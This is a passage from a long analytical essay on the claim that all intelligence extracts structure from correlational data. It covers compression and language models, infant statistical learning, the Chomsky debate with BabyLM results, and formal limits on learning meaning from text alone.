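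Addition modulo 113 shows why this might favour rules over memorized answers. In this arithmetic, you add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Someone who sees no pattern in the answers has to store each answer separately, which takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits per answer.

| What the learner has noticed | What it stores | Approximate cost in bits |
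|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 12,769 answers | 87,000 |
| The order of the two numbers doesn't matter | 6,441 answers | 44,000 |
| The rule | `def f(a,b): return (a+b)%113` | 224 |

The last figure is for 28 characters at eight bits each. It assumes a computer with addition and remainders built in. A machine without them would need a longer program, but still one far shorter than the table. The middle row shows that a learner can find real structure and still miss the rule. If the table held random numbers instead, describing it would almost certainly still take about 87,000 bits.

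This argument has a gap, because the loss counts the bits needed to encode the data given the model but not the bits needed to describe the model. A network that had memorized all 12,769 answers would have zero loss on them, and so would one that had found the rule. Memorizing and finding the rule lead to different losses only on questions left out of training. If a learner memorizes 30% of the table, encoding the other 8,938 answers still takes about 61,000 bits, while a learner that has found the rule needs none.

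One way to close the gap is to count the bits needed to encode each answer before the learner has seen it. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). The sender and the receiver train identical networks as the message arrives, much like Shannon's twins, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the parameters. On a single pass through the addition table, a pure memorizer needs the full 87,000 bits because every question is new to it. A learner that finds the rule after 1,000 questions needs about 6,800 bits for those questions and almost none for the rest.

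Pretraining is closer to this single pass than to repeated drilling, because developers train a model on much of its text only once or a few times. This makes memorization a poor general strategy, but training won't necessarily find the rule. Researchers have trained small networks on this task and examined the method the networks learned.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The novel has a complicated plot, many characters and plenty of clues, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone to name the murderer. Sutskever suggested that a model must have understood the book to predict that name well.

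The example is persuasive about that one word, but the word hardly affects the loss, like the hidden symbol in Williamson's proof. With ten equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer reduces the loss by 3.3 bits. At about one bit per character, which is within Shannon's estimated range for English, the loss over a novel of 500,000 characters is about 500,000 bits. Solving the murder therefore reduces it by less than 0.001 per cent. These reductions can add up across many texts, since keeping track of who knows what also helps predict letters, court reports and gossip. Even so, a model can achieve most of its reduction in loss in easier ways.

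A language model might also name the murderer in a detective novel without solving the crime. An experienced reader suspects the helpful doctor whom the author introduced in chapter two and then seemed to forget. The author chose the culprit in advance and planted clues accordingly, so a model that learns the habits of crime writers has learned part of the process that produced the novel, though this would be of little use in solving a real crime.

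Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the link with compression in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to predict pieces of images and sound recordings, and used the predicted probabilities to compress the data. Chinchilla reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the PNG format, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. It must have picked up regularities from the earlier part of each file, since its parameters hadn't been adjusted for the task. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a model can exploit that without identifying what a picture shows. Chinchilla was also impractical as a compressor, because the model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while each test collection held one gigabyte.

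*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), by David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, addressed the size problem by training models with only millions of parameters and counting those parameters as part of the compressed file. The models compressed unfamiliar audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. They did badly on kinds of data they had never trained on, so not every transformer that predicts well can compress images as Chinchilla did.

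In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 language models. They found that average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text from matching fields, such as computer code for programming tests. "Intelligence" in the title means benchmark scores, so the result can't show whether those scores measure intelligence. Gomes and Shyam add that a model's overall loss is a much better guide to how well it predicts text than to how well it does on reasoning tests.

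These results make it reasonable to expect that a very good predictor has found some of the structure behind its data. They don't show how much it has found, and the addition table shows that this can be much less than the full rule.

### Is the claim true?

The statistician Andrew Gelman turned the sentence into a question for the title of a blog post, *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial…”*. He says there that he doesn't use chatbots and has little to add on the comment's main argument. He thinks it can make sense to credit chatbots, and even robots that play ping-pong, with human-level intelligence. He also agrees with Gary Smith, an economist who often criticizes claims about AI, that it is a serious problem when people think chatbots have an understanding they lack. These views are consistent if "intelligence" describes what a system can do and "understanding"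 requires something more.

The meaning of the claim depends on what "correlational data" covers. The phrase could cover anything a learner picks up from experience, including the results of its own experiments. A child who drops a spoon, for example, has a record of spoons being dropped and noises following. On this reading the claim is nearly trivial, since it means little more than that learners learn from what happens to them. Almost everyone in the dispute, including Bender, would accept that.

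Even then, "all" and "must" are too strong. An atom-for-atom copy of Einstein, assembled by accident a minute ago, would have learned nothing from any data, but most people would still call it intelligent. A defender could limit the claim to intelligence that arises in the usual ways and count evolution as a very slow learner, but including evolution makes "extracting structure from correlational data" even broader.

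In statistics, "correlational data" ordinarily has a narrower meaning that excludes the results of the learner's own experiments. If the claim means that all intelligence comes from passive observation alone, people don't fit it. The introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* says that Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, holds that babies learn by running experiments. Current chatbots don't fit the claim either, because their training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model's output affects what it learns from next.

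The strictest reading also assumes that the learner brings nothing to the data. David Wolpert proved in 1996, in one of the no-free-lunch theorems, that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average in cases they haven't seen. Suppose a learner has seen every answer in the addition table except the one to 100 + 20. There are 113 ways to complete the table, one for each possible answer, and all of them fit what the learner has seen. If they are equally likely, each answer, including 7, has a 1 in 113 chance of being right, so the 12,768 answers the learner has seen don't help it choose.

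Anyone who looked at the table would answer 7, because we expect simple patterns to continue. That expectation is an inductive bias, and it can't come entirely from the data, since the data fit the other 112 tables equally well. A learner could acquire it from earlier experience with other tables, but only if it already had a bias that let it generalize from those. Without any bias, a learner can only store what it has seen. So on the strictest reading, no intelligence can extract structure from correlational data alone.

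A mild preference for simplicity, without detailed knowledge, may be enough for a learner to succeed at a wide range of tasks. Micah Goldblum and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data are far from a random choice among all possible tables. Such data tend to have short descriptions, and neural networks tend to favour short descriptions too. Even untrained language models with random parameters were more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones.

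Bias also affects how much data a learner needs. The comment answers the complaint that models need far more text than children by comparing two equally good chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach the level the other reached in one. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, objects that the gap in data is so large that a baby must be recognizing patterns while a model relies on the sheer amount of data. Slow learning can end in the same ability, as in the chess comparison, but the slow learner may also have learned something different, so models' need for far more text is a reason to check what they have learned.

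A plausible reading between these is that every learner we know of relies heavily on regularities in what it observes, along with some bias and often its own actions. This is less striking than the original sentence, and it leaves the comment's question about depth as the one worth answering.

### From "statistical" to "no understanding"

On any reading, the sentence makes extracting structure from correlational data necessary for intelligence, but not sufficient. A program that makes zip files extracts structure from data by finding repeated strings and storing them once, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. The same goes for fitting a straight line to house prices. Readers who remember only the sentence about correlational data might mistake extracting structure for a sufficient condition, but Chen and colleagues don't, since their case for intelligence rests on the tiers of performance.

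The sentence does refute the common argument that what goes on inside models is shallow because they are "just" matching patterns, rephrasing the web or looking things up in a huge table. *Against LLM reductionism* collects examples of this argument. As the addition example showed, pattern matching is very different from using a look-up table, and only the table has to be shallow. If finding statistical patterns ruled out understanding, it would cast doubt on human understanding too, insofar as people learn that way. A critic needs to say which patterns a model has missed, or what else understanding requires.

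Some critics make objections that don't depend on how models use statistics. Bender and Koller's argument would apply even to a learner that used no statistics, as long as it had only linguistic form to learn from. Others say that models find only shallow patterns, which researchers can test.

A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, tries to make this more precise. He says the *Nature* article gives the parrot argument "short shrift" despite strong theoretical reasons to think language models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. He adds that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too, so the limit matters only in fairly unusual cases.

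Another commenter replies that the distinction breaks down when data have many dimensions. Suppose a model has seen 1,000 examples, and a new one comes from the same source. On any single feature, the new example has a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and largest values seen so far. The chance of this happening on every feature is about 14% with 1,000 independent features, and about two in a billion with 10,000. Real features aren't independent, so these figures don't apply to text. But in this geometric sense almost every new input lies outside the training data, and a model that could only interpolate would fail nearly all the time.

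That answers the strict version of the objection. A problem may still resemble the training data in a looser sense, and a model may do worse as the resemblance decreases. "Interpolation" is too vague a term for predicting when that will happen.

### Replies about minds and mechanisms

Several critics reject the comment's reliance on behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing at both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, says that a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to anything one might type, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that a shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that people have spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, he argues, knowing that engineers built a system to produce human-sounding text should make us less confident that its output shows intelligence.

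The look-up table shows that the right output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But it fails as an explanation of real models, because the table would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. His point about background knowledge is better. If it matters how a system came to produce its answers, then evidence from inside the network matters too, whichever side it supports.

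Maudlin's argument also exposes a tension in the comment. The comment says that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and a big enough table could pass that test. Yet it also says that the question is how deeply a system extracts structure, and answering that often requires looking beyond behaviour, just as a list of correct sums doesn't reveal whether someone memorized them.

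In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the comment treats both people and models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, and we don't fully know how their minds work. He says we do know how language models work, because people designed them to optimize token prediction, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. He would accept that a system had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did.

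No physical system could pass this test once scientists had explained it. If neuroscientists one day traced every step by which a brain produces a sentence, people would fail it too, although nothing about them would have changed. Vannacci's "known mechanism" is also mostly the training objective. "It minimizes prediction error" explains why training kept a certain computation, but not what the computation does when the model adds two numbers. Vannacci concedes that the steps are hard to retrace. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, emphasizes this more, and told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". This answers the letter fairly well, but it also creates a problem for the comment, since people who don't know how the abilities arose can't be sure how deep they are.

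In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus say the comment confuses good benchmark results with general intelligence, which researchers originally defined by flexible performance in a wide range of environments. Developers can train a model on a benchmark or on very similar material, so a high score may be a poor guide to how the model will do elsewhere. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence for their view, because productivity depends on how companies adopt a technology, and the comment had already argued that profitability is a poor test of intelligence. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks describes systems from early 2026 or before, and may not hold for later ones.

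Their best argument is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. The pigeons had evidently found some structure in the pictures, but no one concluded that they could reason about people. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain.

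The study supports the specific criticism that the tested models had learned what ratings look like but not when to hold back. This finding about depth is more useful than the title of the team's preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, which applies equally to crude approximations and extremely close ones.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This is a problem for the comment's headline, but less so for the question about depth, which can be asked about one ability at a time. In the Leiter Reports discussion, for example, a commenter says that law professors have found language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models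 learn from written opinions, and judges often decide for reasons they don't write down.

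## Whether human learning is also statistical extraction

Chen and colleagues' claim covers "all intelligence, human or artificial", so to be correct it must hold for people too. Psychologists have been testing parts of it since the 1990s, when they began to ask how much of a language babies could learn from its statistics alone.

### How infants find words

People don't pause between words when they talk, so an infant who hears "pretty baby" has to discover that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" isn't. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether statistics could be enough to do this. For two minutes, infants heard a flat synthesized voice repeat four made-up words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order and without pauses or stress. The only clue to where a word ended was the transition probability, meaning how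 often one syllable followed another. An n-gram table stores the same ratio for words.

Within a word, the probability of the next syllable was 1; for example, "da" always followed "bi". Any of the other three words could come next, so the probability of a given syllable following the end of a word was about 0.33.

The researchers then played short test items and timed how long each infant kept looking towards a blinking light on the side the sound came from. In the harder of their two experiments, 24 infants heard either words from the stream or "part-words" such as "kupado", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. They listened to the words for 6.77 seconds on average and to the part-words for 7.60, presumably because the part-words seemed newer. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time.

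The infants might have noticed only which items were rarer, since in a stream of 180 words, each word comes up about 45 times and each part-word about 15 times. In a 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, the same three researchers made some words more common than others so that they could compare words and part-words that were equally frequent. The infants still told them apart.

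*Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Infants and adults find similar regularities in musical tones and visual shapes, and so do other species. By 12 months, babies have also learned the sound categories of their language just by listening, and parents rarely correct a child's grammar. All this supports Chen and colleagues. But Aslin and Saffran add that any stream of sound contains infinitely many statistics, so an infant could track every seventh syllable and learn nothing useful. They argue that statistical learning works only because biases, from evolution or earlier learning, limit what the learner tracks. Wolpert's theorem implies the same about learners in general.

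### Whether infants also learn rules

In 1999 Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, reported with three co-workers that seven-month-olds could recognize a pattern in new syllables, which counting syllable pairs can't explain. The infants heard two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with one pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"), and then sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". None of the new syllables had appeared earlier in the experiment, so the infants' counts for every pair were zero. They still listened longer to sentences that broke the familiar pattern. Marcus concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the third syllable is the same as the first".

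This result hasn't held up well. *ManyBabies 3* (2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories on a version of the experiment. It found no sign of rule learning in 30 of its 31 samples, and strong evidence that there was no effect. Four laboratories had already tested 96 seven-month-olds with the original sounds and also failed to replicate the result. Looking times are a crude measure, so infants may still learn such rules in ways that these experiments missed. But the 1999 experiment, which was among the best-known evidence that infants can learn abstract rules this early, is now weak evidence for that claim.

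Rules and statistics are compatible in any case. "The third syllable is the same as the first" is a regularity in the data, and a learner that can represent sameness can extract it. Aslin and Saffran report that infants generalize a pattern broadly when they have heard many different examples and narrowly when they have heard few, as we would expect of a sensible statistical learner. Adults notice that "wo fe wo" resembles "ga ti ga", but where their ability to represent sameness came from is an open question.

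### Prediction in the brain

Many neuroscientists think that the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from its errors, a theory called predictive processing. If they are right, this is an important similarity between people and language models. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard provided early evidence from language in 1980, when they had people read sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks". About 400 milliseconds after the odd word, they recorded a larger electrical response in the brain than after a word that fitted. But the response might reflect the difficulty of fitting "socks" into the sentence after reading it, which would not require prediction.

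Language models gave researchers a more detailed way to test the idea. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from the model's internal activity on the same text, then tested the formula on new text. On two of their three datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the brain activity that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain recordings better.

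In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) studied nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. They found that as the patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, their brain activity carried information about a word several hundred milliseconds before the speaker said it.

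Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) that language models match the brain because they discover features that are useful for many language tasks, whether or not the brain predicts words. A system that translates or just follows sentences has to represent which words are nouns and which are about food, as a next-word predictor does. Goldstein's result has another possible explanation, because neighbouring words in a story are related. If someone has just heard "bread", their brain activity about bread can be used to guess the likely next word, "butter", even if their brain isn't predicting it. Inés Schönmann and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of early signal in the sound of the speech itself, so the signal can appear without any prediction.

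Schrimpf's high scores may also be partly an artefact. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). When they split the data in the usual way, a feature that recorded only the time between two measurements did better than the language models. There is still decent evidence that people anticipate words. But these studies examined adults who already knew their language, so even a perfect match would not show how they had learned it.

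### What children start with

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants are born with "core knowledge", a few systems for reasoning about such things as objects, other agents, number and space. In a 1985 experiment she ran with Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds saw a screen swing backwards through a place where a solid box should have stopped it. They looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box.

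By five months, though, an infant has been awake for well over a thousand hours, which is plenty of time to learn that solid objects block each other. Chicks provide better evidence because experimenters can control everything they see from hatching. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks that had never seen one object hide another. When the object they had bonded with disappeared, the chicks looked for it behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than one too small. They had no data from which to learn this, so the ability must have been innate. Humans may not have the same innate ability, but it would be surprising if evolution had given us nothing like it.

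*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017) argues more broadly that people build models of what causes what, as well as finding patterns. They make these models out of reusable parts, starting from a basic grasp of physics and psychology. One of the paper's examples is Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network DQN practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had played for two hours.

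That comparison is now dated. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which beat the human average across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, so Lake and colleagues were probably right that models help. But it had no built-in knowledge of objects or people, so at least in games this simple, a machine can learn quickly without core knowledge.

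### Whether evolution counts as learning

A defender of Chen and colleagues can reply that evolution extracted this structure over millions of generations. Chicks that lost track of their mothers behind a bush left fewer descendants, so chick genes now reflect how objects behave. This reply has some merit, but natural selection is closer to reinforcement learning than to learning from correlational data in the narrow sense, because the animals acted and the results of their actions determined which genes survived.

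Genes also can't hold enough information to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Recording which of 10¹¹ neurons each connection leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or roughly 460 terabytes. Anthony Zador (2019) calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning*. He argues that genes must encode compact rules for growing a brain, and that such rules can still produce substantial innate abilities, since a colt walks within hours of birth.

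The claim that all intelligence extracts structure from correlational data can be defended by counting evolution as a learner, but it then describes lineages rather than individuals. Anyone who defends it this way has conceded Spelke's point about individual children, and can't use it to show that a child learns the way a language model does. If our ancestors' experience is part of what a child knows, then the words a child hears aren't all the data behind its abilities, and it is also unfair for critics of language models to compare those words directly with the training text of a model that starts from random numbers.

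### Chomsky's argument and the amount of data

The best-known argument for inborn structure is Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He pointed out that what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one. For example, English turns "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", which could result from moving either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. These two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake children hardly ever make. Chomsky thought they heard too few sentences of this kind to learn the right rule from experience, and concluded that inborn constraints, which he called Universal Grammar, rule out the wrong one.

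Language models have no built-in Universal Grammar, yet they form such questions correctly. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi took this as proof that syntax can be learned from text without a Universal Grammar. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald are more cautious in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They see the models as working examples of how a learner could acquire grammar from usage, but don't think the models make linguistic theory unnecessary.

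Both had earlier helped test Chomsky's claim that language models would learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as real ones. With Julie Kallini and others, they trained small GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled versions of it, including one that reversed the order of words and others that placed a grammatical marker by counting words. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), they report that the models learned ordinary English more efficiently. So transformers have biases that favour some languages over others, even though no one built a grammar into them.

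Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, says that learning language from data "actually works". To critics who fault models for failing to draw syntax trees, he replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either. This is a good reply, because using a grammar and describing it are different skills. He also asks whether all 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are too credulous to tell competent language from parroting. This argument is much weaker, because people readily found understanding in ELIZA.

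The main difficulty for Piantadosi is how much text the models needed. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), researchers commonly assume that children hear two to seven million words a year. Even at seven million, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 was trained on. A learner with that much data may not need the constraints a child needs.

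The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes most of this advantage. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) again sets limits of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another in this year's edition. The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

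Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared results from several years. They estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when its grammar is close to an adult's.

| Learner | Words of training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual adults, BLiMP | – | about 90% |
| GPT-BERT (the 2024 winner), BLiMP | 100 million | 86% |
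| GPT-BERT, BLiMP | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 design, BLiMP | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-2 design, constructions from the Chomsky debate | 10 million | 65% |

GPT-BERT seems close to learning language from a human-sized amount of text, and Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from that much, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. But Bazin and colleagues found that models did hardly better than chance on question formation, the case Chomsky made famous, and no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. Networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to prefer the correct rule about the main clause. Bazin and colleagues therefore reject the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky, but they add that the results don't vindicate him either. That seems right, since a failure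 by today's small networks doesn't show that every learner without Universal Grammar would fail.

The comparison favors the models in some respects. They may read their text up to ten times, while a child hears a conversation once. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children, and about a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because a child can see what people are talking about and the models in the main tracks can't.

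Progress also seems to have slowed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's overall score. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the new multilingual track was 80.75% in May 2026.

Outside grammar, the models are much further behind. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gets 50%, the top model in the 100-million-word track scored 59.54% when its developers described it in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). The same developers' other leading entry learned words in an order that had no reliable relation to the order in which children learn them, and for the standard GPT-2 model the relation was negative. Charpentier and colleagues also cite evidence that models need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens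 to develop the mechanism for learning a task from examples in the prompt. Five-year-olds learn new games from a few examples after hearing perhaps a hundredth as many words.

Sight might make up some of the difference. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. A network learned to match frames from it with what people were saying at that moment. Given a word and four pictures from the boy's world, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on a plain background, its accuracy fell to about 35%. So a learner with no inborn knowledge of objects or language can connect some everyday words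 to things from a small part of one child's experience, though it generalizes far less well than a toddler. The 22 categories in the main test were also all visible things, like "ball" and "car", which leaves out most of the words a two-year-old is learning to say.

### Live speakers and recordings

Bender and Koller think that comparisons with children are misleading for another reason. Summarizing their view in her February lecture, Bender said that children learn language in "socially rich, socially situated interactions". For example, a parent says "dog" while parent and child are looking at the same dog, each aware that the other is looking, whereas a model trained on transcripts gets only the word.

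Some of their evidence comes from *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), in which Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants in 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. Afterwards, the infants were about as good as infants growing up in Taiwan at distinguishing two Mandarin consonants that sound alike to English speakers. Other infants got the same amount of Mandarin from the same speakers on video or as sound alone, and did no better than infants who had heard only English.

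The experiment shows that exposure isn't always enough. But social learning could still be statistical, because the infants had to extract the difference between the consonants from what they heard. They paid more attention to a live speaker, so the speaker's presence may have affected how much of the speech they took in. In 2018 Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl found that infants learned better from Mandarin videos when another baby was watching with them, although the other baby taught them nothing. The infants in Saffran's experiments learned from a synthetic voice played through two loudspeakers. But her task took two minutes and involved no meanings, so it doesn't show whether a child could learn a whole language that way.

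Children also vary in how much of this attention they get. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of farmers and foragers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them but still learn to talk. Other studies of children learning English found that speech addressed to the child mattered a lot and overheard speech much less.

In 2025, the BabyLM organizers added a track with some interaction, in which a small model could write text and get corrections or marks from a larger one. Charpentier and colleagues report that these models generally did worse than those that only read. We can infer little from this about Bender and Koller's claim, though, since a program that marks stories for coherence has little in common with a parent who notices what a baby is pointing at.

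The evidence supports the claim that a child helps to produce the data it learns from, whereas a model in pretraining has no influence on its text. This is narrower than the claim that children need social interaction to learn, but it is still awkward for Chen and colleagues. Other people direct a child's attention, answer its babbling and choose what to say next according to what it seems to grasp. Children also run small experiments to find out what causes what.

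### Calling people parrots

Bender's lecture also addressed a question people often ask her: "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She regards the question as an example of dehumanization, which she defines as failing to see another person as fully human, or acting in a way that expresses this failure. In her sense, being fully human means having human rights, having an inner life equal to anyone else's, and being welcomed as one's full self. She cites Alexis Baria and Keith Cross (2021), who argue that comparing brains to computers gives the mind too little credit and the computer too much. They connect the comparison with a long history in which people considered more rational felt entitled to rule over those considered less rational.

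Part of this dispute is factual, and Bender is right about that part under her own definition. In the 2021 paper, a stochastic parrot produces language without reference to meaning and without any intention to communicate. People plainly mean things and intend to communicate them, so Altman's "so r u" is false if he was using the phrase in that sense. If he meant only that people also learn from statistical patterns, the infant studies show that he was partly right.

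The moral part concerns how such comparisons affect people. Someone can say that an eight-month-old keeps track of transition probabilities without denying that she has an inner life. But Bender is right that it is demeaning to tell people they are *just* parrots in order to win an argument about software. A demeaning claim can still be true, and the way to find out is to study how people learn. It would be unwise to let anyone's rights depend on the answer.

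Bender's objection to comparing language models with blind and Deafblind people divides in the same way. She may be right that the comparison insults them, but researchers can investigate what blind adults know about colour, and how they learned it, without comparing them to language models.

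## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

People who learn about colour from conversation already know what many other words refer to, but a base model trained on text alone starts without knowing what any word refers to. Bender and Koller concluded that such a model can never work out what any word means, but they argued mainly from thought experiments such as the octopus. Since then, theorists have looked for proofs, and experimenters have measured how much of the world's structure is reflected in text.

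### What a perfect learner could recover

Unit tests were the awkward case in Bender and Koller's Java example, because they state in text what a program should return. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could gain from such statements, which they call assertions. An assertion states that two expressions have the same value, as `assert 2 + 6 == 8` does in Python. Their imaginary learner has far more information than any real language model, since it can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context and always gets the right answer. It succeeds if it can give each expression a label that lets one tell, in every context, which expressions have the same value.

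The learner always succeeds if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property called strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property, because "2 + 6" equals 8 in every sum. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value as the expression, then labels the expression with that string's position in the order. "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" both lead to "8", so they get the same label. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression itself.

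Most languages aren't like this. The variable x can be 2 in one program and 5 in another, and "she" can refer to different people in different stories. Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner must fail on some languages of this kind. Their example uses programs that check whether a given number is smaller than a hidden number M, which doesn't appear in any program. If the learner has tried every number up to 1,000 and the answer was always "True", M could still be 1,001 or infinite, which would give different answers for 5,000. Asking more questions can't rule out this kind of uncertainty.

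They conclude that in certain settings a learner can't acquire meaning from text alone, though they don't claim to have proved anything about natural language. The example is less damaging to language models than this sounds, because a learner that could run the programs would see the same thousand answers and be just as unsure about 5,000. Its difficulty therefore doesn't come from lacking contact with things outside the text. The proof also requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. According to a footnote in the paper, a learner that only has to handle numbers up to some limit can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions.

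The learner's success with arithmetic is also limited. If it gives "2 + 6" and "8" the same label, it has discovered that they are equal, but not that a spider has eight legs.

### Entailment from prediction

Writers' habits reveal some of the information a learner could get by asking them questions. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which would contradict it, or with "I have a cat", which would add nothing. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that because of such habits, the probabilities of a perfect text predictor would reveal whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation where the first is true.

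The simplest version of the proof assumes a speaker who picks at random from the sentences that are true. In that case x entails y exactly when, after saying x, the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x:

p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats. The speaker knows how many he has and can use only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (at least one) and "John has two cats". If John has two cats, the last two sentences are both true, and the speaker picks each of them half the time.

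| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/12 |
| John has two cats | John has two cats | 1/12 |
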